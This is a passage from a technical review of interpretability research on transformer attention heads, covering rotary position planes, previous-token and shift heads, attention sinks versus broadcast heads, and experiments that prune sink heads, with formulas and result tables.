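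Findings about the very fastest planes differ somewhat. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) calculated positional and symbolic scores for each plane in Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models. Moderately fast planes behaved positionally and slow ones symbolically. The fastest planes of some heads scored high on both measures, which happens when attention is nearly uniform. This could be because most Gemma heads have short vectors in those planes, as Barbero and colleagues found. The method may also hide a shift by one place, because it averages attention over blocks of text before comparing them. A plane that turns by one radian per token completes a full turn in just over six tokens, so its peaks and troughs can cancel within a block.

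A training experiment suggests that the fastest planes are useful but not necessary. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Wikipedia and turned off the rotation in some or all of the planes. With normal RoPE, the model reached a perplexity of 4.463 (lower is better). Turning off the slowest quarter of the planes lowered it slightly to 4.441. Turning off the fastest quarter, which left no plane turning faster than about a tenth of a radian per token, gave 4.459. With no rotation at all, perplexity was 4.859.

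Barbero and colleagues did not report whether that model had shift heads. They could have formed in the same way as in GPT-2 small. If $\varphi$ is a quarter turn in the other direction, the score in a slow plane becomes $-A\sin(g\Delta)$, which falls by about $Ag$ per place. When $g$ is a tenth of a radian, a gap of 4.6 then requires $A = 46$ instead of 920. The current token still scores highest, so the head would again need another way to lower that token's score.

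### What a head could do with position

Several of these studies ran text through a model to find its shift heads. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposed a measure that needs only the query and key matrices. Let $R(\Delta)$ be the rotation that RoPE applies at distance $\Delta$, and $I$ the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Then

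$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\Delta \in D} \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top \big(R(\Delta) - I\big) W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert_F^2}, \qquad D = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\},$$

where the distances in $D$ double until they reach the context length, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator measures how much the rotation changes the head's scoring matrix, and the denominator measures the size of that matrix without rotation. If $\rho = 0$, the scores do not depend on distance at any of the sampled distances, whatever the text.

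Bento compared $\rho$ with each head's induction score on repeated random sequences. Heads with stronger induction behaviour tended to have a lower $\rho$ in all four models tested:

| Model | Rank correlation of $\rho$ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
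| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

This makes sense because an induction head matches content at any distance. But $\rho$ measures a head's capacity to use position, not whether it does so on a given text, and Bento tested it on induction heads, so $\rho$ alone does not identify shift heads.

To see why, suppose a head uses a single plane, and its key weights in that plane are orthogonal and equally strong. Each term in the average is then $2 - 2\cos(g\Delta)$. For distances up to 4,096, $\rho$ is about 1.9 if the plane turns by one radian per token and 0.02 if it turns by a ten-thousandth of a radian. The angle $\varphi$ does not appear in the formula, so a head that attends to the previous token would have the same $\rho$ as one that uses the same plane to attend to the fifth token back. The measure also gives equal weight to all input directions, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that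 real token vectors cluster around a single direction.

To favour the previous token, a head needs the right $\varphi$ as well as the right speed. Expanding the cosine separates the two parts of the score:

$$A\cos(g\Delta - \varphi) = A\cos\varphi\,\cos(g\Delta) + A\sin\varphi\,\sin(g\Delta).$$

The first part has the same value for a token one place back and a token one place ahead, so only the second part distinguishes them. In the plane from the earlier example, removing the second part leaves $5.4\cos\Delta$, which is 5.4 at distance zero and 2.9 at distance one, so the head would favour the current token.

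Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed this sine part from one head at a time in three RoPE models and measured the loss on an induction task. In every model, the largest increase came from one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores. Removing the sine part from that head raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3 8B. Removing it from most other heads, including other strong previous-token heads, had almost no effect.

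The weights also differ between encodings. A matrix that rotates vectors has complex eigenvalues, so Li ranked the heads in each of seven models by the relative size of the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$. The five strongest previous-token heads had a median rank between the 79th and 89th percentiles in the three RoPE models. The median was between the 14th and 26th percentiles in the other four models, three with learned position vectors and one with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. The separation is clear, but Li tested only seven models, and only one used ALiBi.

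Removing part of a trained head does not show whether training could have found another solution, so Li also trained small two-layer RoPE models on an induction task while penalising the sine part until it vanished. A previous-token head still formed in all five runs, but it took about 1.4 times as many training steps as usual. Without the sine part, a head gives the previous and next tokens equal scores, but the causal mask hides the next token. In models with learned position vectors, Li instead forced $W_Q^\top W_K$ to be symmetric, and these models also learned the task, although the average time rose from 600 steps to 1,740. The position encoding thus affects which kind of shift head a model learns most easily, but it did not limit these small models to one mechanism.

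## Attention patterns measured in pretrained models

To compare their toy model with a full-sized language model, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 2 a single prompt, "My name is John. What is my name? Your name is", and plotted the attention maps of some of its heads. (They call the model Llama2-6B, probably meaning the 6.7-billion-parameter version usually called 7B.) A head in the first layer looked like a shift, and a head in the twenty-eighth looked like a broadcast. After viewing more maps from the same prompt, they concluded that both operations are common, with shifts more common in shallow layers and broadcasts in deep ones. They also suggested that the close similarity of the deep layers' maps explains why removing several consecutive layers near the output hardly affects performance.

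This is weak evidence for a model with 1,024 heads. Zhang and colleagues did not score how closely any Llama head matches either pattern, count the heads that match, or remove any of them. They knew that the shift stayed the same for every test sequence in the toy model, but one prompt can't show this for Llama. A head that looks like a broadcast may also only be attending to a sink. Other researchers have since measured attention patterns across whole models on much more text, though mostly to answer other questions.

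### A score for previous-token heads

The usual measure is the previous-token score, the average weight on the preceding token, which Gonon and colleagues also used for their toy models. For example, a head might have this pattern on four tokens:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0.8&0.2&0&0\\ 0.1&0.7&0.2&0\\ 0.1&0.1&0.6&0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries just below the diagonal are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the score is 0.7. How much a score means depends on the length of the text, as in the toy tasks. The table gives the scores of three simple patterns. The Llama prompt has about 14 tokens.

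| Pattern | 4 tokens | 14 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shift | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weight on all permitted tokens | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.006 |
| All weight on the first token | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

On a four-token sequence, a head that always attends to the first token gets a third of the full score, because the first token immediately precedes the second.

There is no agreed threshold for calling an attention head a shift head. Cheng and colleagues used the same average for any distance and required a score of at least 0.1 on texts of 6,000 tokens. Equal weights would give about 0.001 for the previous token, so 0.1 is far above chance, but a head that scores 0.1 still puts 90% of its attention elsewhere. Most of the heads they identified kept at least half of their original score on random tokens. The shifts they found at distances of more than 1,000 tokens are much weaker,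 scoring around 0.001, only a few times what equal weights would give at that distance.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) instead divides a head's attention to the target by the attention the target would get if all weights were equal. A head needs a ratio of 100 to count as part of a previous-token circuit. Under the paper's formula, the ratio cannot exceed the number of tokens in the text, yet Xu reports values of a million and more. Xu probably divided by the head's measured attention to other positions. If so, a head with a weight of 0.999999 on the previous token would score a thousand times higher than one with 0.999, although the two do practically the same thing.

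Any threshold for identifying previous-token heads is somewhat arbitrary, because these heads do not form a separate group. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scored heads on repeated sequences of random tokens and found that previous-token scores fell gradually from the highest head down. The operation may also be spread across heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into small components that can extend over several heads. In that model, one head gave most of its attention to the previous token, but many others gave it a substantial share. A pair of components, one in the queries and one in the keys, produced the behaviour in several heads of the same layer, and a list of heads above some threshold would miss most of this shared behaviour.

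### When previous-token heads form

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, applied the previous-token score to Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The study covers 36 models, with nine random seeds for each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through 16 checkpoints of every model and recorded the highest score of any head. Twelve of the checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

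The highest score began to rise at around step 1,000 in all four sizes, after about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of training. One curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. Xu found similar timing in three larger models (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token). Their previous-token and induction heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. The OLMo models were trained on different data from Pythia, so the early start is not limited to one model family.

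Trott also correlated the training curves of every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are slightly less impressive than they look because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, and only four checkpoints cover the remaining 99% of training.

In larger models, previous-token attention started earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. Part of the higher peak could come from taking the maximum over more heads. Pythia 14M has 24 heads and Pythia 410M has 384, so the best head of the larger model would tend to score higher even if its heads were no better on average. Trott's regression does not separate this effect from a real difference in how heads specialise.

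The layer where the strongest head formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across the four sizes, previous-token attention tended to peak in the middle layers, but this varied a lot. Dividing previous-token attention by the attention each token gives itself, as Trott did, also changed the results for layers but not for timing.

### What it takes for two heads to correspond

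Trott asks more broadly when a finding about one model should carry over to another, and proposes five "axes of correspondence", separate ways in which components of two models can match. The last column gives examples for previous-token heads.

| Axis | What matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the components do | Removing either head harms the same kind of prediction |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | Both heads are about halfway through the model |
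| Developmental | When they form in training | Both heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | Both heads feed an induction head in a later layer |
| Configurational | The geometry of their weights or activations | Both heads use the same arrangement of queries and keys |

Two heads can match relationally but not configurationally. A possible example is the previous-token heads of GPT-2 and Llama. Both may feed induction heads, but the matrices Li analysed look quite different in models with learned position vectors and models with rotary encoding.

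Trott holds that only the functional axis is strictly necessary to show that two circuits do the same thing, though the other axes can strengthen the case. However, the Pythia study tests only the developmental and positional axes. It identifies previous-token heads by their attention patterns, which Trott calls necessary but not sufficient evidence of their function.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence has the same gap between their toy model and Llama 2. They showed the shift's function in the toy model by replacing it with an exact shift matrix, but in Llama 2 they observed only that the attention pattern looked similar. This resemblance does not settle any of the five axes, though the depth claim, if it held up, would be evidence on the positional axis.

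### A census of Mistral-7B

The most detailed count so far is in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026). Oskin measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B send their attention on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels, then sorted the attention by each key's relation to the query, for example whether the key was the previous token, an induction target or a distant content word.

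Sixty percent of the attention went to sinks, which Oskin treats as idle attention and leaves out of all the other shares. The previous token received 8.1% of what remained, or about 3% of the total. Since some of the categories cover many more positions than others, it helps to divide each local share by the number of positions:

| Distance from the query | Share of non-sink attention | Average per position |
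|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 1 (the previous token) | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| 9 to 16 | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 17 to 64 | 12.7% | 0.3% |

The previous token therefore received about three times as much attention as an average token two to eight places back. It received more than any other single position, but most local attention was spread over a wider range of nearby tokens. Beyond 64 tokens, content words received 18.4% of attention and function words, such as articles, received 17.3%. Induction targets received 3.4%.

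The previous token received more non-sink attention than any other category in 214 heads, about a fifth of the model's heads, even though that category contains only one position. Distant content words ranked first in 490 heads, and tokens 17 to 64 positions back ranked first in 208. In the median head, however, the top category received only 23% of the non-sink attention.

Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure. At least 195 of the 214 previous-token heads must therefore be diffuse, since only 19 heads in total were not. The result depends on how fine the categories are. When Oskin merged them into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure "local" heads. A head that divides its attention among the last ten tokens is diffuse under the fine categories and pure under the coarse ones. Such a head does not perform a clean shift like the one in the identity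 task, however it is classified.

The census also tests whether previous-token heads help predict the next token directly. Oskin took the 16 heads with the most previous-token attention and turned them into simple copying rules, such as predicting the token that follows the attended one. These rules improved agreement with the model's top prediction by at most 0.08 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 points for heads that attend to distant content words. A small gain is expected, because the token that follows the previous token is the current one, and words seldom repeat immediately. The test does not show whether these heads prepare information for later layers, which is their role in an induction circuit.

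Other measurements in the paper suggest that they do. Oskin estimated how strongly each nearby token contributes to the key at a given position when later heads attend to it from far away. The position's own token contributed a vector of length 4.9, the token before it 2.6, and the tokens two, three and four places back 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3. The keys thus contain a record of several earlier tokens, with closer tokens recorded more strongly. The two-layer construction of D'Angelo and colleagues stores a similar record, but with each of the $k$ tokens equally clear.

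If later heads use this record, they should attend more to places where more of the preceding text matches. Oskin compared the attention on possible induction targets with each head's average attention at the same distance. Targets received 1.7 times the average after a one-token match, 3.8 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. Oskin likens this to the exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found in models trained on synthetic data. The comparison fits the step from one token to two well, since attention more than doubles, but the next step adds only about a fifth.

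Attention may level off because Mistral's matching heads mostly use the nearest two tokens. It could also level off because a head that already puts much of its attention on a target can add little more. In either case, the census links the patterns to the toy results better than the Llama maps do, since it covers what the shifts make possible as well as how they look. The census is still correlational, and Oskin did not remove any heads in it.

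### Automatic ways of sorting patterns

Previous-token scores and Oskin's categories only find patterns that someone has thought of in advance. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used an image model to find patterns instead. They treated attention maps as pictures, hid half of each one and trained the model to fill in the missing half. The training set contained 72 million maps from three StarCoder2 models, which write code. They then clustered the image model's descriptions of new maps.

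The clusters included diagonals, vertical lines and nested squares, which Katzy and colleagues had not seen described before. In one cluster, attention was strongest on the last few tokens, with fainter diagonal bands further back. They compare it to an induction head, but strong attention to the last few tokens looks more like a blurred shift. When they gave the models random tokens, few clear structures remained and the squares disappeared. One remaining pattern looked like the diagonal cluster. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that shift heads keep working on random text.

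The method covers every head in models with up to 1,920 heads, but it cannot be used to count shift heads. Katzy and colleagues clustered each head's maps separately, so a diagonal cluster in one head is not formally linked to a diagonal cluster in another. Similar squares also ended up in different clusters when their sizes differed. The researchers used only Java code, cut to 256 tokens, and took the logarithm of the attention weights because the image model could not learn from the raw weights. The logarithm makes weak patterns easier to see, so a prominent band in one of these images may represent very little attention.

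Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, compared attention maps with nine templates, including bands, blocks and an "arrowhead", which has one full row and column plus the diagonal. The method can reorder the tokens to improve the fit. It labels each map with the template that leaves the least squared attention outside it, after correcting for the template's size. On passages of 512 tokens, the arrowhead fitted best in 69% of cases for GPT-2, 67% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 80% for Qwen2.5-7B. Blocks fitted best in most of the remaining cases, and thin bands and diagonals together made up only a few percent of the total.

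Shifts may be more common than this result suggests, because squaring the weights makes the largest ones count for much more. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a sink and 0.2 to the previous token, the squares are 0.36 and 0.04, so the sink counts nine times as much as the previous token instead of three times. Such a head would probably be labeled an arrowhead, but Oskin's census excludes sinks and could count it as a previous-token head. The two results are therefore compatible, even though one finds thin bands in a few percent of cases and the other finds that attending to the previous token is the main use of a fifth of all heads.

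The arrowhead label is also stable. A typical arrowhead head received the same label on 96% to 99% of passages, compared with 64% to 74% for other heads. The reordering mattered for Qwen2.5-7B. On a quarter of the passages, all of which began with "The", the sink was not the first token. Without reordering, the arrowhead share on those passages was below 2%. A method that looks for sinks only at the first position, as Xu's does, can miss these sinks.

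Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to reproduce attention patterns with short Python programs. They showed a language model examples of a head's attention and asked it to write a program that predicts the whole pattern from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, at a total cost of about $150. To score a program with the predicted pattern $\hat P$, they used the overlap

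$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(P_{ij}, \hat P_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(P_{ij}, \hat P_{ij})} ,$$

which is 1 for a perfect prediction. Suppose a program predicts an exact shift for the four-token pattern above. The smaller entries add up to 3.1 and the larger ones to 4.9, so the overlap is 0.63. The scale is fairly strict, since that program places 78% of the attention correctly.

The main text reports an average overlap of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama 3B, using the best program for each head. The appendix gives lower averages of 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. Even at the lower GPT-2 figure, the programs place about three quarters of the attention correctly. BERT, whose heads can attend in both directions, was harder to predict, and in all the models a substantial share of heads scored below 0.6.

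The best program for a head was almost never the one written for it. In TinyLlama this was true of 99.9% of the heads, and choosing from the whole collection raised the average overlap from 0.28 to 0.67. This suggests that a few general programs fit most heads, while the attempts to describe particular heads often failed. Attention sinks also make high scores easier to reach. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, a program that always points there gets an overlap of 0.82 but does not describe the other 10%. Hayes and colleagues think that the best-fitted heads are largely sinks.

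### Whether shifts come early and broadcasts late

Several of these studies recorded how patterns change with depth, so they can be set against the claim about Llama.

| Study | Models | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 | Shifts | Broadcasts |
| Ermakov | GPT-2, two Qwen2.5 models | Wide local patterns in the first three or four | Mostly sinks |
| Xu | Several, up to 7 billion parameters | No first-token heads in the first two | First-token heads common |
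| Trott | Pythia | Previous-token attention rises towards the middle | Previous-token attention falls |
| Hayes and colleagues | GPT-2 | First-token programs most common | More syntactic programs in the middle |
| Oskin | Mistral-7B | Sinks strongest at layer 2 | Mix of non-sink attention almost unchanged |

Ermakov's result is the closest to the claim that shifts come early and broadcasts come later. The order of the patterns was nearly the same in all three models, with local attention first and vertical stripes afterwards. But most of the early heads attended to a whole neighbourhood, whereas a shift attends to a single distance. The later stripes mark attention sinks, and the templates do not measure whether useful information moves from the sinks to other positions. The result therefore supports only the weaker claim that local attention comes early and sinks come later.

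Hayes and colleagues' results for GPT-2 conflict with even the weaker statement, since they found first-token programs mainly in the early layers. The choice of text may explain part of the disagreement. They used simple children's stories, and in a short text the first token is often also a nearby one, so a program that points to the first token can fit a local head well. Ermakov used encyclopedia passages of 128 and 512 tokens, which make it easier to distinguish attention to the first token from attention to nearby tokens. Hayes and colleagues also used a language model to sort the programs into types, and they warn that heads of the same type can behave differently. Ermakov's measurement is probably more reliable on the question of depth.

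In the Mistral census, attention within 64 tokens made up 48% to 57% of non-sink attention in every group of layers, and distant content words made up 18% to 19%. These shares should have changed if deep layers had largely replaced local attention with broadcasting, so the census seems to contradict the claim about Llama. However, the published breakdown by depth groups the previous token with everything else within 64 tokens, so attention could move from the previous token to earlier tokens in that range without changing the total.

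Broadcasts are even harder to find in the census. Oskin classifies newlines, the first 64 positions and any token that receives more than 5% of a passage's attention as sinks. A content word that many later positions read, like the key item in the identity task, could easily exceed 5% and be excluded from the comparison. The sinks' share of attention does not rise steadily with depth either. It was 84% at layer 2 but only 35% to 39% at layers 0 and 13 (counting from zero). The census is therefore evidence against a simple division of labour between shallow and deep layers, at least in Mistral, but it cannot rule out that sharp shifts are more common in the shallowest layers.

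There is some evidence that previous-token heads are in early layers. Oskin used the weights to trace which earlier heads contribute most to the keys that 248 later heads rely on. For 167 of them, the strongest contributor was in layer 0 or 1, and these contributors gave about half of their attention to the previous token, far more than heads in general. This method favours heads that feed others, so it does not show where previous-token heads are in general. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports the highest previous-token scores mainly in the middle layers of the model it examined, which is also where they tended to be in Pythia. A shift has to come before the head that uses it, but it need not be in the first few layers. GPT-2 small's sharpest previous-token head, for example, is in the fifth of its twelve layers.

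## When many positions attend to one: broadcast or idle head

A vertical stripe in an attention map can come from a head that broadcasts, as in the identity task, or from one that attends to a sink and adds almost nothing. The stripes in the Llama 2 maps of Zhang and colleagues could be either kind.

### Why an idle head still has to attend to something

Attention weights sum to one, so a head cannot turn off its output by giving every position a weight of zero. If it spread its attention evenly, it would add the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream, even if that average were useless to later layers. The head can avoid this by attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero. For example, if the other value vectors have length 5 and 98% of the attention goes to a position with a value of zero, the output has a length of at most 0.1. When the head has nothing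 useful to add at most positions, those positions all attend to the same place, which produces a stripe in the attention map.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, produced this behaviour with a small artificial task. Each text begins with a start token and mostly follows the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare, so a model usually needs only the current letter to predict the next one. But after any of three trigger characters, the next token repeats the one just before the trigger. In a one-layer model with one head, the feed-forward part learned the letter-pair frequencies and the head did the copying. The head acted as a previous-token head at triggers and was idle everywhere else. When idle, it attended to the start token, which had the shortest value vector in the text.

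Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a similar task. At one marked position, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, and at all other positions it must output zero. As a one-layer model's error approaches zero, its attention to the start token must approach 1 at all the unmarked positions. If an unmarked position kept giving ordinary tokens a fixed share of its attention, its output could be zero only if the values of those tokens were close to zero, but then the marked position could not compute their average. For deeper models, the result guarantees a sink only at one or more positions in at least one layer.

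The proof depends on the attention weights having a fixed sum. Ran-Milo also constructed a one-layer model that solves the task without attending to the start token. It uses ReLU, which can set every weight to zero. But a language model can probably still work with a little unwanted output, so we can't tell from the theorem how many of the model's sinks are necessary.

### Two toy tasks that produce the same stripe

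In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to be idle at some positions and another to broadcast, then looked for measurements that distinguish the two. The inputs in both tasks are 32 random vectors with 64 entries each.

In the no-op task, a single head must output zero at some positions and reproduce the input vector at the rest, so a head that is always idle fails. The sign of the input vector's dot product with a fixed direction determines which output is required. In the trained head, the positions that required zero attended to one token, whose value vector shrank almost to zero. This solution formed fastest when the two cases were about equally common. It also formed when a shortened copy of the input replaced the zero target.

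In the broadcast task, one token is the source, and a two-layer model must add a rotated copy of it to every position:

$$y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*}.$$

Here $R$ is a fixed rotation and $j^*$ is the position whose vector has the largest dot product with another fixed direction, so the source's position varies between inputs. In the first model Fesser and colleagues describe, nearly all positions attend to the source in layer one, and each position attends mostly to itself in layer two. The source's value vector has a norm of about 5.5, similar to those of the other tokens.

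The attention maps for both tasks contain a stripe. The difference lies in the values.

### Measuring the value and the update

If a head attends almost entirely to one position and still outputs almost nothing, that position must have a short value vector. Fesser and colleagues proved how short. Suppose that each position in some group gives at most a share $\epsilon$ of its attention to anything other than the sink $s$, that the head's output at those positions is never longer than $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V$. Then

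$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon} .$$

The output is the sink's value times its weight, plus a remainder from the other positions that is no longer than $\epsilon V$. For the total to be no longer than $\delta$, the sink's part can be no longer than $\delta + \epsilon V$, and dividing by the smallest possible weight gives the bound. With 5% of the attention elsewhere, a largest value of 5 and an output of at most 0.1, the sink's value can have a length of at most

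$$\frac{0.1 + 0.05 \times 5}{0.95} \approx 0.37 ,$$

or about 7% of the largest value.

The bound weakens quickly as the stripe fades. It rises to about 1.4 when 20% of the attention goes elsewhere, and to 5.2 when half does, which is above the largest value and so rules nothing out. The other values can then cancel a large contribution from the sink. Even with a sink value of zero, the head might not be idle, since the other half of the attention could still produce an output of length 2.5. It is therefore better to measure the head's output directly when the stripe is faint.

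The other diagnostic tests whether every position receives nearly the same vector. Let $U$ be a matrix with one row for each position, containing the vector that the head adds there. Its stable rank is

$$\text{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U \rVert_F^2}{\lVert U \rVert_2^2} ,$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries and the denominator is the square of the largest singular value. If four positions receive the same vector of length 1, both are 4 and the stable rank is 1. If they receive four orthogonal vectors of length 1, the denominator is 1 and the stable rank is 4. A broadcast therefore has a stable rank near 1, while a shift usually has a much higher one, because each position gets the value of a different token. Fesser and colleagues classify a sink with a very short value as a no-op, and one with an ordinary value and a stable rank near 1 as a broadcast.

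They then changed what the sink supplied in the trained models and measured the effect. For these tests they used a variant of the no-op task that includes a token that is the same in every input. Positions that needed no update gave this token 99.3% of their attention, and positions that needed one gave it 1.2%. The token's value vector had a length of 0.063, against 7.9 for ordinary tokens. The table shows the mean squared error after each change. For the broadcast task, they changed the second layer.

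| Change at the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another input | 0.500 | 2.01 |
| Remove attention to it and rescale the rest | 0.144 | 2.27 |

The no-op task requires the sink but not its value. Without the sink, idle positions have to attend to ordinary tokens and receive unnecessary updates. The result for an ordinary token's value also shows that the attention weights can transmit a value, so the head is idle only because the sink's value contains almost nothing to transmit.

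The third row contains the strongest evidence from the broadcast task. The output was wrong for the original input because it had moved close to the right answer for the other input. Its error against an answer built from the other input's source fell from 1.91 to 0.23. An ordinary token's value disturbed the output just as much but did not bring it closer to that answer.

The first layer of this model also had a strong stripe, with 93% of the attention on the source. Setting the source's value to zero there raised the error to 4.37, but inserting another input's source value barely moved the output towards that input's answer. The first layer's stripe was therefore necessary but did not carry the content that the model passed on. Perhaps it helped the second layer find the source.

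### What the diagnostics found in vision transformers

The pretrained models that Fesser and colleagues tested were all vision transformers, which process sequences of small image patches instead of text.

The sinks in DINOv2-G, a large image model, fell into two groups. Most of those in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as the baseline, which indicates a no-op. In the deeper layers, many sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank near 1. A single model can therefore contain both kinds of sink, and they can't be told apart from the attention map alone.

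The causal tests supported this classification. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero hardly changed the final patch vectors, while giving it an ordinary value or removing the attention to it changed them much more. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero had a large effect. But replacing it with the same head's sink value from another image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value, because the heads added nearly the same vector whatever the image showed.

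This result shows a third possibility between an idle head and an informative broadcast. A head can add a large vector to every position that carries no information about the input. Such a head passes both diagnostics for a broadcast because they measure the size of the shared vector and how widely the head distributes it, but not whether the vector varies between inputs. In the identity task, the key item's vector does vary, since it contains the answer.

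### First-token sinks in language models

In most language models, the usual sink is the first position, and the causal mask limits what it can broadcast. The first position can attend only to itself in every layer, so its vector never contains information about the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same start token, each head's value vector at that position is also the same for every text. The attention weight on the position can still vary, so a head could in principle use it to signal, for example, that it has found no match. But the head cannot use the first position to pass on a name from later in the text. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so any position can collect information about the whole image. Their broadcast sinks are therefore weak evidence about first-token sinks in language models.

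These sinks are common. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. In the Llama 3.1 family, these made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model, or more than 12,000 of its 16,128 heads.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a deep model from over-mixing. Each attention layer blends the vectors at different positions, and after too many rounds the vectors become hard to tell apart. A sink slows this down. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens. A small change in one token's value then reaches every reader at a tenth of its size, and after two such layers a hundredth remains along any one path. If 90% of the attention goes to the start token and the other ten tokens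 share the rest, these fractions are a hundredth and a ten-thousandth. (The residual connection still preserves each position's own vector.)

To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. Without the start token, the change affected the other positions much more. If the argument is right, models trained on longer texts should also have stronger sinks. To check this, they trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, cut to different lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, although the models reached similar losses.

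Over-mixing explains why it is useful to attend to a position that contains no information about the other tokens. A constant vector of any length would keep the tokens from mixing, so this explanation does not require the position's value to be small. The evidence for small values comes from measurements. In one example from the Gemma head that switches between attending to apostrophes and to the start token, Barbero and colleagues found that the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), researchers have confirmed small sink values in BERT, vision transformers, Llama and OLMo, but the mechanism that shrinks them is still unclear. Guo and colleagues propose that strong attention to the sink and a small value there reinforce each other during training.

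How a model directs its attention to the first position is a separate question. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it through GPT-2 small, where each query includes a learned constant vector $b$ as well as the part computed from the token. The attention score therefore contains the term

$$b^\top k_j ,$$

which depends on the key but is the same for every query. The feed-forward part of the first layer turns the first position vector into one with three extremely large entries. In most later layers, these entries make $b^\top k_1$ much larger than the same term at any other position, so nearly all queries favour the first position.

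They tested this account on 300 texts of 40 tokens, measuring how much the tokens in the second half of each text attended to the first position.

| Change to the model | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Remove the first token's embedding, keep its position vector | 0.56 |
| Remove the constant $b$ from the queries | 0.25 |
| Disconnect the three large entries from the keys | 0.37 |
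| Give position one the position vector of position two | 0.02 |

The sink thus depends on the position and hardly at all on the word there. Other models have sinks without these components. Many, for example, have no constant in their queries, so they must produce the stripe in some other way. As Ran-Milo and colleagues point out, the study explains how GPT-2 small forms its sinks but not what they are for.

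### Removing the heads that attend to a sink

If sink heads are idle, removing them should do little harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from three models and measured each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing heads that attended strongly to the start token, which were concentrated in the deeper layers, hardly changed the score. Removing heads that attended less to the start token had more varied effects and sometimes lowered the score noticeably.

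Removing one sink head may do little harm because the head is idle or because several others broadcast the same thing. Removing many sink heads together is more informative, because duplicates can no longer replace one another. Sok and colleagues also did this, starting with the heads that attended most to the start token and making no other adjustment to the model.

| Model | Pruning ratio | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
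|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 59.7% → 59.4% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 70.1% → 69.0% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
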